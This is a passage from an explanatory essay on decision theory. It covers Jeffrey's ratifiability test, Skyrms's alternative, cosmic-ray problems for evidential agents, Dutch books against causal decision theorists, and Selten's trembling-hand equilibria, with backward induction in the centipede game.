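Jeffrey made the same assumption about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must separately confess or stay silent. With Sobel's numbers, each gets −4 if both confess and −1 if neither does. If only one confesses, he gets 0 and the other gets −10. Each prisoner thinks the other will very probably decide as he does. If one prisoner's slip is no evidence of what the other does, only confessing is ratifiable, for the same reason that only two-boxing is.

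Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever would stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. Suppose one prisoner has decided to confess. If he does, the other almost certainly confesses too, and he gets −4. If something keeps him silent, it has almost certainly kept the other silent as well, and he gets −1. So confessing fails the test and silence passes. Jeffrey was sure that confessing was still the right choice and accepted that his test had given the wrong answer.

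A very small dose of van Fraassen's idea is enough to change the result in Newcomb's problem. Let *t* be the chance that, if the agent slips, the predictor was tracking what she would do and not what she would decide. If she has decided on one box and takes both by accident, she can expect

$$991{,}000 - 980{,}000\,t$$

dollars. This falls below $990,000 once *t* exceeds about one in a thousand, at which point one-boxing passes. Two-boxing fails at the same point, because accidentally leaving the $1,000 behind is now good news about the other box. The agent may think that she will almost never slip, and her choice would still turn on whether the predictor had some slight ability to foresee it.

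Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's variant is plausible. It is hard to see why one prisoner would have a stroke if and only if the other did. A predictor who foresees slips is easier to imagine. In the textbook's version, the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before. The scan might reveal a damaged nerve that will make the agent's hand miss, but not a truck that will hit the agent on her way to the boxes.

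Sobel's own counterexample needs no such coincidence. A man at the cinema would like some popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out, so he has decided not to get any. He also believes that when there is popcorn, and only then, the word POPCORN flashes on the screen too briefly for him to notice, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if it influences him. Suppose that he has finally decided to stay in his seat. If he then finds himself walking to the lobby, the signal has probably moved him, so there probably is popcorn. Going then looks better than staying, so the decision to stay fails Jeffrey's test. Now suppose that he has finally decided to go. There is probably popcorn, and if something like a stroke kept him in his seat, that would be no evidence against it, so the decision to go passes. The test therefore favors going to the lobby, even though he is nearly sure that there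 is no popcorn.

In a later book chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey concedes that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases" and questions whether Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. He argues that the problem specifies too much. Suppose the agent is 99 percent confident that the prediction matches her choice, whichever choice she makes, and 99 percent confident that her choice matches the prediction, whatever the prediction is. It follows that she is exactly 50 percent confident of taking both boxes. But as she makes up her mind, that figure has to move towards 0 or 100 percent, so the other numbers can't all stay the same. Jeffrey concludes that she isn't so much making a decision as discovering one that some hidden cause has already settled. The argument is less damaging if the problem fixes only how reliable the prediction is given each choice, since the agent's confidence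 in her choice is then free to change. It also wouldn't help his test in the choice between $1 and $100, which involves no prediction.

### The choice between $1 and $100

Eve, the EDT agent who faces the cosmic ray, can apply Jeffrey's test without knowing how likely a ray is. If only a ray can make her act differ from her decision, then whenever the two differ, a ray has hit her and she needs a $1,000 check-up.

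| Supposed final decision | Value of taking the $1 | Value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | −$900 |
| $100 | −$999 | $100 |

In each row, the best act is the one she decided on, so both decisions pass the test. An Eve who habitually settles for the $1 can apply it correctly and find nothing wrong with her habit. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that ratification doesn't help with problems of this type.

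The calculation is correct, but it depends on the ray being the only possible cause of a slip. Suppose that Eve's hand also picks up the wrong bill, harmlessly, with a small probability *s*. Ignoring the tiny chance that both happen at once, the probability of a ray is now

$$P(\text{ray} \mid \text{decides on 1, takes 100}) = \frac{p}{p+s}$$

where *p* is again the chance of a ray. Taking the $100 is better than taking the $1 if this fraction is below 9.9 percent, which it is once *s* is a little over nine times *p*. So if rays strike one time in a million and Eve fumbles ten times in a million, her decision for the $1 fails the test and only the $100 passes. The test corrects a clumsy Eve but not a dexterous one, although the two face practically the same choice.

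The timing of the ray also matters. Suppose that it changes Eve's decision by scrambling her deliberation, and that any slip afterwards is harmless. Her decision may then be strong evidence of a ray, but the bill she then picks up is no further evidence of one. If *r* is the chance of a ray given her decision, taking the $100 is worth 100 − 1,000*r* and taking the $1 is worth 1 − 1,000*r*. The $100 is better by $99 whichever decision she supposes, so only the decision to take it passes Jeffrey's test. But comparing the expected values of her two decisions can fail in this case.

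If the ray strikes after Eve has decided, and both decisions pass Jeffrey's test, the obvious way to break the tie is to compare their expected values. This comparison favours the $100 as long as rays are rare, but Eve could have made it at the start and reached the same answer without the test.

It is also not a neutral way to break ties in general. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) describes a "nice demon" who predicts which of two acts an agent will choose and arranges a reward for her if he is right. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain that he has predicted correctly, and at the outset she is 90 percent confident that he predicted the first act. Both acts are ratifiable. Conditional on deciding to perform it, the first act is worth 1 and the second is worth 2. But the demon has already made his arrangements, and on her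 present odds the first act is worth 0.9 and the second 0.2. An evidential tie-break therefore picks the second act and a causal one picks the first, which is the dispute Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. The dispute doesn't arise for Eve, because the ray is equally likely whichever decision she makes.

### Real slips and imagined ones

Jeffrey's test, as Sobel formalises it, also requires the agent to think a slip is possible. If she is certain that she will do what she decides, she gives zero probability to deciding on one act and performing another, so the comparison is undefined, as it was for Emmy. Real slips raise a further problem, because their causes may be evidence about other things the agent cares about.

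Skyrms gives a definition without slips. The agent divides the possibilities into states of the world that her act can't influence, such as whether the opaque box is full. She works out how likely each state *K* would be if she learned that she was going to do *a*, and then asks how well *b* would turn out in those states:

$$U(b \mid a) = \sum_K P(K \mid a)\, V(b \wedge K)$$

Act *a* is ratifiable if *U*(*a* | *a*) is at least as high as *U*(*b* | *a*) for every alternative *b*. The agent does not have to imagine how she could end up doing *b* after choosing *a*. According to Skyrms, Rabinowicz calls this property stability in *Ratifiability and stability*, first published in 1988. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) also asks the agent only to suppose that she has irrevocably chosen an act and to compare the causal expected utilities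 she would then assign.

In Newcomb's problem, Skyrms's definition yields the same four figures as Jeffrey's test. It also handles van Fraassen's prisoners. If one of them supposes that he will stay silent, the other will probably stay silent too, and confessing would then be worth almost 0, against −1 for silence. So silence fails and confessing passes, whatever might have caused a slip. The definition also gives the right answer for Eve. Her act can't influence whether there is a ray, so if she supposes that she will take the $1, a ray is very unlikely, and taking the $100 instead would be worth almost exactly $100. Only taking the $100 is therefore ratifiable. The result for the man in the cinema is a little better than before, since staying in his seat now passes, but going to the lobby still passes too.

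These improvements come from a causal judgement about which states the agent's act can influence. Jeffrey had wanted a theory without causal notions, and his test avoided them by introducing decisions as separate events that come before actions. Skyrms remarks that once an agent has identified the right states, the simplest way to find the best act is to maximise expected utility over them, as causal decision theory recommends. He seems right about this. A harmless slip, unlike a cosmic ray, can stand in for Pearl's *do* operator because it changes the act while leaving the agent's evidence about everything upstream of the act unchanged.

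Sometimes no act passes Jeffrey's test. In an example Joyce takes from Andy Egan, an agent is aiming a gun at King Alfred. Killing him would usher in a golden age, worth 10, but if she shoots and misses he will have her tortured, worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. Thirty percent of people like her have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble and would make them miss. The lesion also gives 70 percent of them the nerve to shoot. Only 10 percent of people without the lesion shoot, and they always hit. The lesion is therefore 75 percent likely if she shoots and 12.5 percent likely if she refrains. If we suppose she has chosen to shoot, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5, which is worse than refraining. If we suppose she has chosen to refrain, shooting is worth 7.5, which is better than refraining.

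Here the malfunction hypothesis is reasonable, because her willingness to shoot is evidence that her hands will fail her. Egan thinks she should refrain. Joyce argues that she should keep revising her beliefs as she notices which way she is leaning, until she thinks the lesion 50 percent likely and both acts are worth 0. She may then do either. Skyrms says that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well take the one with the highest current expected utility, and Rabinowicz recommends the same. At her initial 30 percent credence in the lesion, that act is shooting.

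### What an agent can choose

Most of these calculations list acts as the agent's options, as if choosing an act guaranteed that she would perform it. The philosopher John Pollock called this assumption "action omnipotence" and argued against it in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002). People regularly fail to do what they set out to do, so a theory that ranks actions as though success were certain can recommend an excellent action that the agent has little chance of performing. Replacing actions with attempts helps, since the value of an attempt includes the chance of failure, but an agent can also be unable to try.

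One response is to leave such cases out. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, notes that an agent's hand may "tremble" and that it isn't clear how a theory of practical reasoning should handle this. He restricts his theory to choices that the agent can be virtually certain of carrying out. Jeffrey takes a similar line in *Decision*, where calling an act an option is shorthand for saying that the agent can make it very probable. He imagines a smoker who believes that his genes give him either a 90 percent or a 50 percent chance of continuing to smoke. Jeffrey says that neither quitting nor continuing is an option for this smoker, and that people who have "quit" many times will recognise the situation.

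It is sensible to leave very unlikely possibilities out of a shopping plan, but an EDT agent can't safely ignore them, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a ray is enough to make Eve turn down the $100.

Brian Hedden proposed a more thorough change in *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012), arguing that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make. What she ought to do given her beliefs then doesn't depend on facts she has no access to, such as whether her arm is about to fail. On this view Eve's options are her two decisions, so she compares those and chooses the $100.

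On Hedden's view, a physician who decides on 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has chosen the right option, yet she has plainly not done what she should have done for the patient. Hedden can answer that his theory concerns which choice was rational and that her carelessness is a separate failing. A harder case for him is an agent who would receive a large payment just for deciding to do something unpleasant. If decisions are the options, she has a strong reason to decide to do it even if she expects never to do it, and many people doubt that anyone can make a decision for that kind of reason. Something can also interfere before the agent decides. A phobia may prevent someone from deciding to touch a spider, and a ray may scramble Eve's deliberation while she believes that she is free to decide either way. Eve may therefore be mistaken about which options she has, even if all her options are decisions.

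Hedden's view nevertheless shows why it is odd to apply Jeffrey's original test to Eve. The test compares taking the $1 after deciding on it with taking the $100 after deciding on the $1. Eve cannot choose that second outcome, because it happens only if a ray strikes her. She can decide on the $100, but that decision is in the other row of the table, and the test never compares the rows.

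## Bets against an agent that ignores its own faults

Eve gives up $99 because she expects a fault whenever she imagines taking the $100. An agent can also lose money by making the opposite mistake of ignoring its own faults.

Demski and Garrabrant's example of the fork in the path, where the agent goes left because it associates going right with damage, comes from *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Nate Soares and an anonymous correspondent that Rob Bensinger published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares adds a premise to the choice between $1 and $100: the agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray hits it. As before, an EDT agent makes this true by taking the $1, while a CDT agent makes it false by taking the $100.

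Soares concludes that anyone can control an EDT agent by telling it suitable facts about itself, since its own choice then makes them true. He thinks the point of running a decision theory on a machine is to make bad futures impossible, so he counts it as a merit of CDT if putting a CDT agent into a description of a bad outcome makes the description contradictory. His correspondent suspects that such problems are ill-posed. Soares replies that every deterministic agent has to reason about impossible situations, and that what matters is which ones it imagines.

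This defence works only when the unusual action is the better one. If the right-hand path is worse anyway, a CDT agent also goes left, and it still goes right only when something is wrong with it. It must also estimate how bad the right-hand path is, and a bookmaker can profit from that estimate.

### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose it money whatever happens. Abram Demski argues in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a CDT agent is open to one if its causal expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation:

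$$E(V \mid do(Act = a)) \neq E(V \mid Act = a)$$

If a bet is part of the choice, the CDT agent values it causally, like everything else about its options. But it values bets offered before or after the choice by its ordinary probabilities. The bookmaker can therefore sell it a bet at one price and buy the bet back at another.

Demski's example is Death in Damascus. An agent can stay in Damascus or run to Aleppo, and Death has already predicted where it will go and is waiting there. Soares notes in the exchange with his correspondent that the plain CDT rule gives no stable answer, because each city looks safer as soon as the agent settles on the other. In some versions of CDT, the agent looks for an equilibrium instead. Demski's agent is equally likely to stay or run, and when it treats its act as independent of Death's prediction, it gives itself a 50 percent chance of escaping. It also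 knows that Death always finds it. The bookmaker makes two offers, in utils (units of utility).

1. As part of its choice, the agent may pay 1 util for a bet that pays 3 if it survives. On its causal expectations the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.
2. Immediately afterwards, before it learns anything, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 utils to promise to pay 3 if it survives. It has now acted and sees no chance of surviving, so it accepts again.

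The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent loses 0.5 utils. It can foresee this loss, but the second offer arrives whether or not the agent accepts the first, and it can't stop itself from accepting the second. Refusing the first bet therefore still looks like giving up 0.5 utils.

Demski concludes that causal expectations should equal conditional ones, though he is unsure how much weight a Dutch book argument deserves. His conclusion is awkward at the fork because it leads to the reasoning that he and Garrabrant criticise. Most of the agent's right turns are due to damage, so its conditional expectation for going right is very low. If its causal expectation must match, the agent should expect to be damaged when it considers going right.

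### The cosmic-ray version

A commenter called Diffractor objected that the argument doesn't apply to this case. In Diffractor's version, going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10 utils, and a ray subtracts another 1,000. The causal expectation for going right is about −10. The conditional expectation is about −1,010, because a right turn almost certainly means a ray. Going left is better by either measure, so the fear of damage doesn't change the choice.

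Diffractor assumed that the bookmaker must get the agent to go right to profit from the difference. The bookmaker could charge 1 util for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. Going right is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, so a CDT agent does it deliberately. But since a healthy agent would now go right, doing so is no longer evidence of a ray. The two expectations therefore agree, and the bookmaker can't buy the bet back cheaply.

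Demski replied with bets too small to change the decision. He set the chance of a ray at one in a million and the chance that the agent goes right at random, as exploration, at one in a billion. If a ray always sends the agent right, then

$$P(\text{ray} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 10^{-9}} \approx 99.9\%$$

Demski's first attempt uses bets that apply only if the agent goes right. Before deciding, the agent agrees to lose 0.01 utils if it goes right and to receive 0.02 if there is also a ray. While deciding, it agrees to receive 0.001 if it goes right and to lose 0.02 if there is also a ray. It loses 0.009 utils overall if it goes right, but nothing if it goes left. Demski wanted a loss in both cases, so he tried again.

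In the second version, before deciding, the agent can pay a millionth of a util for a bet that pays 2 utils if it goes right and there is a ray. The chance of that is one in a million, so the bet is worth 2 millionths of a util and the agent gains a millionth on average. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers it a tenth of a millionth of a util to agree to pay 2 utils if the same thing happens. If it accepts both bets, the 2-util payments cancel and it loses 0.9 millionths of a util.

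It should accept the first bet. Whether it accepts the second depends on what it supposes when it values the bet.

| What the agent supposes | Chance of going right with a ray | Value of the second bet, in millionths of a util |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its ordinary beliefs | 1 in a million | −1.9 |
| Its act is set to going right | 1 in a million | −1.9 |
| Its act is set to going left | 0 | +0.1 |
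| Its decision is set to going left, and a ray may override it | 1 in a million | −1.9 |

The agent accepts the bet only on the third reading, where it treats going left as settled and so rules out the accident it is betting on. This is the second form of the self-correctness assumption, that the agent will do what its reasoning selects. But an EDT agent that conditions on going left also gives the accident probability zero, and accepts for the same reason. With Demski's numbers, the bet therefore works against any agent that treats its chosen act as certain to succeed, whichever of the two theories it follows.

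Combining his two attempts gives a bet that does depend on CDT. Before deciding, the agent pays 6 billionths of a util for the first contract of the first attempt, under which it loses 0.01 if it goes right and receives 0.02 if there is also a ray. That contract is worth about 10 billionths in advance. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers it 3 billionths to take the opposite side. If a CDT agent sets its act to going right, it thinks a ray very unlikely, so it values the opposite side at almost 0.01 and accepts. If it sets its act to going left, the contract is void and it accepts for the 3 billionths. Either way, it loses 3 billionths overall. An EDT agent that went right would expect a ray and refuse the second offer, so it has no certain loss as long as it can still refuse at that point.

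### How strongly to expect a fault

Demski's argument assumes that the agent assigns the action a nonzero probability. If the agent were certain of going left, it would pay nothing for a bet that applies only when it goes right, and the conditional expectation would be undefined. Demski accepts this limit and is willing to require that the agent explore. He also assumes that the bets don't change the agent's decision. He suggests keeping them smaller than the difference in utility between the actions, but acknowledges that this may not be enough in general and that the bookmaker may need to balance the bets so that they don't favor any action over another.

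If both assumptions hold, the agent at the fork should bet at 99.9 percent that a right turn means a ray. If it explored one time in a thousand instead, it should bet at about 0.1 percent, and its causal and conditional expectations for going right would differ by only about 1 util. The Dutch book penalises a mismatch between the two expectations, but it doesn't determine how often a sound version of the agent ought to go right.

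The penalty is also very small. Demski points out that the loss shrinks in proportion to the probability of the action, so even large mismatches lose an agent little if they concern actions it hardly ever takes. A CDT agent facing Eve's choice takes the $100 and ends up with the $1 only if a ray strikes, which happens one time in a million. Its causal and conditional expectations for taking the $1 differ by about $1,000, but a contract covering that difference would be worth only a tenth of a cent in advance. Eve's expectations match perfectly, but her way of reasoning costs her $99 every time she chooses. If those were the only two ways to reason, the CDT agent's would be better, even with its losses to the bookmaker.

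One reader of Demski's post blamed the agent's model of the world instead of EDT, arguing that an agent confident of going left has a false belief if it goes right. But an EDT agent with that belief will usually go left and make it true, as Eve does when she settles for the $1.

### The causal decision theorist's reply

The best reply is to treat the decision, rather than the act, as what the agent sets. A CDT agent that sets its decision, and allows that a ray may override it, refuses Demski's second bet, as the last row of the table shows. The combined version doesn't work against this agent either. A ray that strikes after the decision is equally likely whatever the agent decides, so each decision's causal expectation equals its conditional expectation, and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The agent can still bet at 99.9 percent that a right turn means a ray, but it doesn't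 use that figure to work out what would happen if it decided to go right.

This reply is weaker against faults in the agent's reasoning, because the decision is itself evidence of damage, and treating it as simply set ignores that evidence. The two expectations differ again, and the Dutch book applies to decisions as it did to acts.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can also lose money when someone has predicted its decision. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore has only a 25 percent chance of holding the money, so he loses 25 cents on average. But a CDT buyer treats the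 contents as fixed. Since at least one box must be full, he thinks one of them is at least 50 percent likely to hold $3. He buys that box because he values it at least 50 cents above its price.

The seller can turn this into a certain loss by scheduling the offer for Tuesday and letting the agent pay 20 cents on Monday to cancel it. The agent treats his Tuesday choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

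Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies open to the causal decision theorist, beginning with the claim that nobody could predict him well enough. But a seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can make a profit by adjusting the amount in the boxes. People are predictable enough for this in similar games. By October 2020, an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A buyer who tosses a coin avoids the loss in the original offer, but the seller can empty both boxes if she sees him toss it. The remaining options are to call the scenario irrelevant, accept the loss, modify CDT or give it up. Modifying CDT looks the most promising for hardware faults, because setting the decision is already a modification of this kind, and the modified theory still recommends taking both boxes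 in Newcomb's problem.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) builds a Dutch book from a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes without knowing whether she has woken before. It concludes that CDT loses such bets because it lets outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision. Escaping Death is one such outcome, but going right undamaged is possible as long as the agent explores. On Demski's figures, it accounts for about one right turn in a thousand, and it is the outcome the agent most needs to think about when considering going right on purpose.

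## Trembling hands in games

In a game, a player has to allow for other players' faults as well as her own, and her best move may depend on how they would respond to a mistake that nobody has made yet. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the economist Reinhard Selten (1975) made such mistakes part of the definition of rational play. He assumed that every player's hand may tremble, meaning that there is a small probability that the player makes a move other than the one intended.

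Selten was refining the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. That definition tests each strategy only against what the other players intend to do, so it allows strategies that would be foolish if anyone made a mistake. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) points out that some equilibrium strategies do worse than others against opponents who make mistakes.

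### The limit of small mistakes

Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Ann plays Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

(Up, Left) is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who departs from it alone gets 0 instead of 1. (Down, Right) is also a Nash equilibrium, because if Bob plays Right, Ann gets 2 whatever she does, and the same is true for Bob if Ann plays Down.

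Now suppose that Bob intends to play Right but plays Left by mistake with probability ε. Ann's expected payoffs are

$$\text{Up: } 2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon = 2 - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{Down: } 2(1-\varepsilon) = 2 - 2\varepsilon$$

If Bob slips one time in a hundred, Ann's expected payoff is 1.99 from Up and 1.98 from Down, so she should play Up. By the same calculation, Bob should play Left if Ann may slip, so (Up, Left) is the only equilibrium that remains once slips are possible.

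Selten's general test works as follows.

1. Give every move a small minimum probability, so that no player can avoid it altogether.
2. Find an equilibrium of this altered game. Each player gives the minimum probability to every move that is not a best reply to the others.
3. Shrink the minimum probabilities towards zero and follow the equilibria as they change.
4. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such a sequence.

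In *Lecture 4*, Weibull (2015) quotes Selten's description of the idea, which is to treat full rationality as what remains when the limits on rationality are gradually removed.

The precaution leaves Ann and Bob with 1 each instead of 2. As in Eve's choice between $1 and $100, making mistakes rarer doesn't help, because Up is still the better reply when the chance of a tremble is one in a billion. But Ann's reasoning is sound and Eve's isn't, because Bob's hand is equally likely to tremble whatever Ann does, and she doesn't treat her own move as a symptom of anything.

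### Costly mistakes and cheap ones

Selten's test doesn't say which mistakes are more likely. Suppose that each player can also overturn the table, which always costs that player 5. If only the other player does it, someone who chose Up or Left loses 2, while someone who chose Down or Right gets 0. Overturning the table is worse than either alternative, whatever the other player does. Yet adding it to the game rescues (Down, Right). If Bob intends to play Right but plays Left with probability ε and overturns the table with probability δ, Up is better than Down for Ann by

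$$\varepsilon - 2\delta$$

This is negative if the two mistakes are equally likely, so Ann plays Down. The same goes for Bob, and (Down, Right) passes.

Roger Myerson pointed out in 1978 that useless options can affect Selten's test in this way, and he proposed a stricter one. In a proper equilibrium, costlier mistakes are much rarer. Whenever a strategy *s* has a lower expected payoff than a strategy *t*, the player's probabilities must satisfy

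$$P(s) \leq k\,P(t)$$

for some small number *k*, and the equilibrium must be the limit as *k* goes to zero. In the example, playing Left instead of Right costs Bob almost nothing, while overturning the table costs him about 7. So δ must be a tiny fraction of ε, Up is better for Ann again, and (Down, Right) fails.

Myerson's test compares mistakes by the same player. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* also compares mistakes by different players, so that everyone regards a mistake that doesn't lower the payoff of the player making it as more likely than any mistake that does, even if different players would make them.

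The assumption that more harmful mistakes are less likely is plausible for people who take more care when more is at stake. It is less plausible for hardware, since where a cosmic ray strikes doesn't depend on how much harm the resulting error would do. People can also do serious harm with a small slip, as when a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5.

### Trembles at every move

Selten's earlier test for games with several moves, now called subgame perfection, requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium even in later parts of the game that they don't expect to reach. He introduced trembles because this test still allowed some unreasonable strategies. He also divided each player into several agents, one for every situation in which the player might have to move. These agents share the player's payoffs but tremble independently, so a slip at one move doesn't make a slip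 at the next more likely. Selten proved that every finite game in which the players forget nothing has at least one perfect equilibrium.

A player therefore has to guard against her own later slips. Jean-François Mertens devised a game in which this leads her to choose a dominated strategy. Two players vote secretly on which of them should carry out an easy task, and both benefit if it goes well. If each votes for the other, an outsider does it without fail; if each votes for herself, a coin decides between them. A player who will do the task properly can't do worse by voting for herself, and sometimes does better. But if she thinks she is at least as likely to bungle it as the other player, she votes for the other. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, confirm that Selten's test can allow such dominated strategies when trembles occur at each move, though not in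 games where each player chooses a whole strategy at once.

In Eric van Damme's alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player allows for the others' past and future mistakes but assumes that she will make none herself from now on, even if she has already made several. This is the second form of the self-correctness assumption. Mertens preferred quasi-perfect equilibrium because it excludes dominated strategies. The self-correctness assumption is false of a player whose hand trembles, but it stops her from giving up a good plan just because she might make a mistake at a later step.

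### What an odd move shows

In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced, two players take turns to stop or pass. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives payoffs that look like this when the game has eight turns:

| | 1 Ann | 2 Bob | 3 Ann | 4 Bob | 5 Ann | 6 Bob | 7 Ann | 8 Bob | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
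| Bob gets | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At turn 8, Bob prefers 10 to 9, so he stops. Ann can foresee this, so at turn 7 she takes 8 instead of the 7 she would get by passing. Bob can foresee that too, so he stops at turn 6. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn, back to the first, where Ann stops and takes 2, although both players would have done far better by passing at every turn.

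Suppose Ann passes anyway. Bob has to interpret a move that, according to this argument, a rational player would never make. On Selten's account, her pass was an independent slip. Ann will almost certainly stop at her next turn, so Bob should stop now. Even if she has passed three times, each pass was a separate slip, and he should still expect her to stop.

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, finds this unreasonable. He argues that a player who departs from rational play gives evidence of irrationality, and that the other players would be foolish to ignore it when they plan their responses. Ann's passes may come from a lasting fault that will make her pass again.

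Bayes' theorem shows how quickly that evidence builds up. Suppose that an ordinary Ann slips and passes 1 percent of the time, independently at each turn, and that Bob initially gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an Ann who always passes. After she has passed *k* times,

$$P(\text{always passes} \mid k \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.01^k}$$

At each of his turns before the last, Bob can stop, or pass and plan to stop on his next turn. Passing loses him 1 if Ann then stops and gains him 2 if she passes, so he should pass if he thinks the probability that she will pass again is greater than one third.

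| Times Ann has passed | Chance that she always passes | Chance that she passes next time | Bob's payoff if he stops | Expected payoff if he passes and then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.5% | 6 | 6.52 |
| 3 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 8 | 9.97 |

After one odd move, a slip is still a much better explanation, so Bob stops. After two he should pass, and after three he can be about 99 percent sure that Ann always passes. Each pass multiplies the odds of this by 100, so a more trusting Bob who started at one in a million would reach 99 percent after four passes instead of three.

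If Ann's fault will recur, it doesn't matter to Bob whether it is in her reasoning or in its execution. Execution errors can recur too: Norman's driver, who ended up at home out of habit, is more likely than a stranger to miss the same junction tomorrow. Treating trembles as independent is therefore reasonable when explaining one surprising move, but not three.

The calculation assumes that a sound Ann passes only by accident. If she knows how Bob reasons, she may pass on purpose to look like someone who always does. At turn 3, for instance, she could take 4, but if a second pass would persuade Bob to keep passing, she could take 6 at turn 5. If Bob expects this, her second pass is weaker evidence that she always passes. According to *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, economists had already shown that even slight uncertainty about whether players are rational can greatly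 change what rational players do.

### How much backward induction assumes

Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, examines the argument in a model without slips. He assumes that the players begin with common certainty of rationality, meaning that each assigns probability 1 to everyone being rational, to everyone assigning probability 1 to this, and so on. He gives several reasons why Ann might pass at the start of a four-turn game. She may be irrational and choosing at random. She may be rational but think that Bob chooses at random. Or she may think that Bob is rational but expect him to mistake her for someone who chooses at random.

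If Bob thinks Ann is choosing at random, on Aumann's payoffs he expects 4.5 from passing now and stopping at his next turn, compared with 4 from stopping now. So Ann may have a good reason to pass if she thinks Bob will believe she is choosing at random. Ben-Porath credits Philip Reny with proving that common certainty of rationality cannot hold after her first pass. After that, Ben-Porath sees no clear reason to prefer one explanation of her pass to another. He proves that players who start the four-turn game with common certainty of rationality may stop at any of the first three turns, not just the first.

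Ben-Porath restores backward induction by allowing players to make mistakes in carrying out a strategy, but not in reasoning. If the players are also commonly certain that every such mistake is possible but improbable, they must choose their backward induction strategies. Bob can attribute any number of Ann's passes to these mistakes, so he never has to doubt her reasoning.

This theorem is more general than Selten's model in that it lets Bob think one slip makes another more likely. But the chance of a further slip must stay small whatever has happened so far, and Bob's 99 percent expectation after three passes breaks that condition. The theorem therefore shows what follows if he keeps believing in slips, but not that he ought to.

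The best-known defence of backward induction is Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). It proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in every game where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Rationality here is what Aumann calls substantive rationality, which means that each player would choose rationally at every one of his turns, including those he knows will never come.

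Critics objected that the argument undermines itself, since it relies on what would happen if Ann passed, and her passing would end the common knowledge of rationality. Aumann considers the objection unsound, and his 1998 paper also shows how to avoid it in the centipede game. He assumes only that the players will choose rationally at the turns they actually reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start.

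1. Consider the latest turn that play can reach under this assumption. Suppose that it is turn 5, which is Ann's.
2. Everyone knows that play will go no further, so Bob knows that Ann will stop if she gets the chance.
3. For play to reach turn 5, Bob must pass at turn 4. But he then gets 5, and he knows that he could have had 6 by stopping.
4. So Bob chose irrationally at a turn that came, which contradicts the assumption.
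5. The same argument works for every turn except the first. Ann therefore stops immediately.

The proof is valid and doesn't depend on what anyone would do at a turn that is never reached. Its weakness is how much the players have to know. Aumann warns that knowledge must mean absolute certainty, not just belief with probability 1. In his model, whatever a player knows is true, so no later move can refute it. Ben-Porath's players can be certain of something false, so his theorem and Aumann's don't conflict. But a player who thinks that a hand might slip or a cosmic ray might strike doesn't have Aumann's kind of knowledge about anyone, including herself.

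Binmore's complaint is different. Ann's reason for stopping must be her estimate of what would happen if she passed, and he says that Aumann's theorem reaches its conclusion without one. If she thought Bob likely enough to pass in turn, stopping would be a mistake. Binmore illustrates this with a three-turn game, where he defends an equilibrium in which Ann stops but Bob would pass with probability one-third if he got the chance. On Aumann's payoffs, passing is then worth exactly as much to her as stopping:

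$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 4 = 2$$

This equilibrium fails Selten's test. If Ann may slip at her first turn, Bob's plan matters, and he should stop for certain as long as a further slip is unlikely. His plan makes sense only if, after seeing Ann pass once, he thinks she is one-third likely to pass again, in which case he is indifferent too. So whether the equilibrium is reasonable depends on what Bob would infer from a pass, and the payoffs alone don't determine that.

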